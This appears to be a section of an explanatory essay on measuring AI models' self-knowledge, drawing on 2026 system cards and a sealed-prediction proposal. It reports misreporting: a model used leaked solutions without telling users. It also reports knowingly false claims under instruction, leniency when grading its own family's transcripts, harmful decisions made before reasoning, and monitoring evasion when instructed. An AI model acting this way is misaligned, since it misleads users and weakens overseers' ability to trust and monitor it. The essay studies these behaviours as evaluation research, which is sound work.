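Developers publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, keeps several of these capacities apart. Its automated audit covers about 4,100 investigations per model and includes three relevant measures:

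| Measure | What it compares | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour consistency | Repeated runs of the same or similar scenarios | Whether the model can describe its behaviour |
| Coherence between actions and views | Self-descriptions, especially about ethical decisions, and actual behaviour | Why the two match |
| Unfaithful thinking | The model's reasoning and what a reader of its visible output would expect | Whether the reasoning caused the answer |

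The definition of coherence does not specify whether the self-description was in the context during the behaviour, so a good score could partly reflect the description's influence on the behaviour. "Unfaithful thinking" is also narrower than unfaithfulness in the usual sense. If the bank's model from the earlier example had reasoned about an income threshold and then rejected the applicant, the reasoning would have surprised nobody, even though the postcode caused the rejection.

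Another test comes closer to checking causes. Anthropic gave models coding tasks whose solutions were already somewhere in the files, so evaluators could compare a model's account of its work with a known source of the answer. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Anthropic also decoded the activations of an early version of the model and found that it had sometimes apparently decided to take a harmful action before reasoning at length about whether to take it. Most of these transcripts had been flagged as concerning, so they don't show how often this happens.

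Anthropic scores factual knowledge as the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, counting declined questions as zero. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.57. On 1,000 questions, a model could get this score by answering 785 correctly and 215 incorrectly, or by answering 570 correctly and declining the other 430. The second model would be far better at recognising what it doesn't know. Anthropic also publishes the shares of correct, incorrect and declined answers, which would distinguish the two.

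Developers sometimes use "calibrated" more loosely. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card for the next version, in which Anthropic calls the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it overestimates the originality of small variations on existing work. To measure calibration in the strict sense, evaluators would have to ask the model for the probability that each idea is new and compare those probabilities with how often the ideas are new.

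A low agreement score can also have causes other than ignorance. On MASK, a test of whether models contradict their own stated beliefs under pressure, Mythos 5.1 was less honest than other recent Claude models. Anthropic found that the model often recognised in its reasoning that a claim was false but made the claim anyway, because it had been instructed to and considered the harm low.

### Interviews about the model's own situation

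Anthropic had another Claude model interview Mythos 5.1 about its circumstances, with around 25 interviews for each of 41 questions. Mythos 5.1's positions scored 7.53 out of 10 for consistency, where 8 means essentially the same position each time. It rated its situation 4.41 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.66 for Claude Opus 5. Its rating differed by 0.69 points depending on whether interviewers tried to lead it towards a positive or a negative answer. That is more than the 0.25-point difference between the two models, so ratings are only comparable if the interviewers behave the same way.

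Consistent answers may still be generic. Anthropic compared different models' claims and found that Mythos 5.1 made the same substantive points as Opus 5. This could reflect generic knowledge or similar training. Anthropic considers the similarity unsurprising because documents such as Claude's constitution, which sets out the values Claude is meant to have, change little between models.

In 93.9% of its responses, Mythos 5.1 said that it might be answering positively only because it had been trained to. Anthropic doubts that this comes from advanced self-awareness and suggests that the training data may contain discussions of the problem. Anthropic also interviewed the model at regular intervals during the later stages of training and found that the model's views settled early. Running behavioural tests at the same points would show whether statements and behaviour change together.

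The card also gives a good example of changing only the subject of a question. Anthropic had Claude grade transcripts of bad behaviour, telling it either that Claude had produced them or that another company's model had. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient towards Claude by 0.1 points out of 10. The bias is small, but it is relevant to any evaluation in which Claude models judge each other.

### Monitoring what a model thinks

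OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on hallucinations, deception and monitorability, which is how well someone can detect misbehaviour by observing the model, for example by reading its chain of thought. The card reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Monitorability differs from faithfulness because a single revealing remark may be enough to catch a model planning a theft, even if the rest of its reasoning is misleading.

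OpenAI says its evidence of evasion comes mostly from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. These results show what Astra can do when asked, but not how often it does so unprompted. The card reports tests with and without such instructions separately. OpenAI later clarified that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### A proposal for sealed predictions

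Most of the experiments in this field take place within minutes. A proposal from August 2026 would test whether a system with lasting memory can predict its own behaviour in later sessions. Nobody had run it when it appeared. It has five steps:

1. Researchers fix a list of questions about the system's future choices, such as whether it will hold or revise a position under pressure. They leave out behaviour that is nearly always or nearly never present.
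2. The system makes its predictions, which the researchers keep out of its memory.
3. Outside observers predict the same choices from records of the system's past conversations. They receive more of this history than the system itself has.
4. After a delay, the researchers create the situations, using the same version of the model.
5. They subtract the observers' accuracy from the system's accuracy, and also report both figures.

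If the system scored 74% and the observers 66%, the margin would be eight percentage points. The proposal gives a 65% chance that such a system would beat the observers, and a 70% chance that its advantage would shrink as the delay grew.

The design combines session separation with an observer comparison, and the delay would show how long self-knowledge lasts. But giving the observers extra history makes a tie hard to interpret, because that history could make up for real inside knowledge that the system has. Adding a second group of observers with exactly the system's own records would be better. Leaving out rare behaviour also excludes much of what developers worry about, such as blackmail. And a positive margin would not prove that the system has a representation of itself, contrary to what the proposal assumes, because the system might just simulate its reaction to each situation.

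### Cost

The strongest practical objection to these controls is their cost. Apart from the fine-tuning, the evaluation of Alder and Birch requires about 6,000 short conversations per model, and two thirds of them serve only to estimate the effect of random variation. Most evaluators couldn't afford that many runs of a task in which an agent works for hours. Outsiders also often can't fine-tune a closed model.

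Evaluators can start with the controls that take the least work and stop when a claim fails. Calculating the base rate needs no new data, and repeating the 200 disputes in separate conversations was enough to show that Birch's statements did not predict its behaviour. If even that is too much work, the evaluator can make a narrower claim, such as "the model's statements matched its behaviour when both were in the same conversation."

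Observing a model in invented scenarios is a poor substitute for observing it in the scenarios they resemble. This was the most expensive method Blandfort and Pawar tried, and its results had an average correlation of only +0.14 with the behaviour they wanted to predict. The correlation was much higher for agentic misalignment (+0.56), so the method's value may depend on the behaviour.

### The choice of comparison models

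Evaluators can change the result of an observer comparison a great deal by choosing different observers. Without Alder's sibling among the observers, the best outside model would have predicted Alder with 64% accuracy, and Alder's advantage would have grown from 13 points to 19. If the observer had been a nearly identical copy of Alder, the advantage might have disappeared, because the copy could simulate Alder's reactions almost as well as Alder can.

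Evaluators should therefore choose the observers before they see the results, and report results for close relatives and unrelated models separately. An advantage over unrelated models is enough for a developer who wants to know whether asking the model is worth the effort. A claim of privileged access requires an advantage over close relatives. Similarly, when Blandfort and Pawar use other models' behaviour to predict a model's behaviour, they exclude versions of the same model that differ only in whether they reason first.

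### Hiding modest self-knowledge

Strict controls could also hide real self-knowledge. A model may correctly predict that it tends to give in on questions about law, and another model may predict this equally well. If the evaluator subtracts what the second model can predict, the first gets no credit, even though it was right about itself. Blandfort and Pawar accordingly say that self-predictions need not beat the average behaviour of other models. They use that average to separate shared tendencies from those specific to one model. An evaluator who finds no advantage should report that outsiders can predict the model's behaviour as well as it can, and should not conclude that the model lacks self-knowledge.

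A small advantage is also easy to miss. If exactly one of two forecasters is right in a quarter of disputes, as with Alder and its sibling, a study needs about 2,200 disputes to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point advantage. With 200 disputes, the interval around the estimated advantage extends about seven points in each direction.

Large studies can still find modest effects under strict controls. After Blandfort and Pawar removed what other models' behaviour could predict, a small correlation remained, and it was positive in 52 of 87 combinations of model and evaluation. A smaller study might find an advantage of two points with an interval from −5 to +9, which is compatible both with no self-knowledge beyond what outsiders have and with a useful amount of it.
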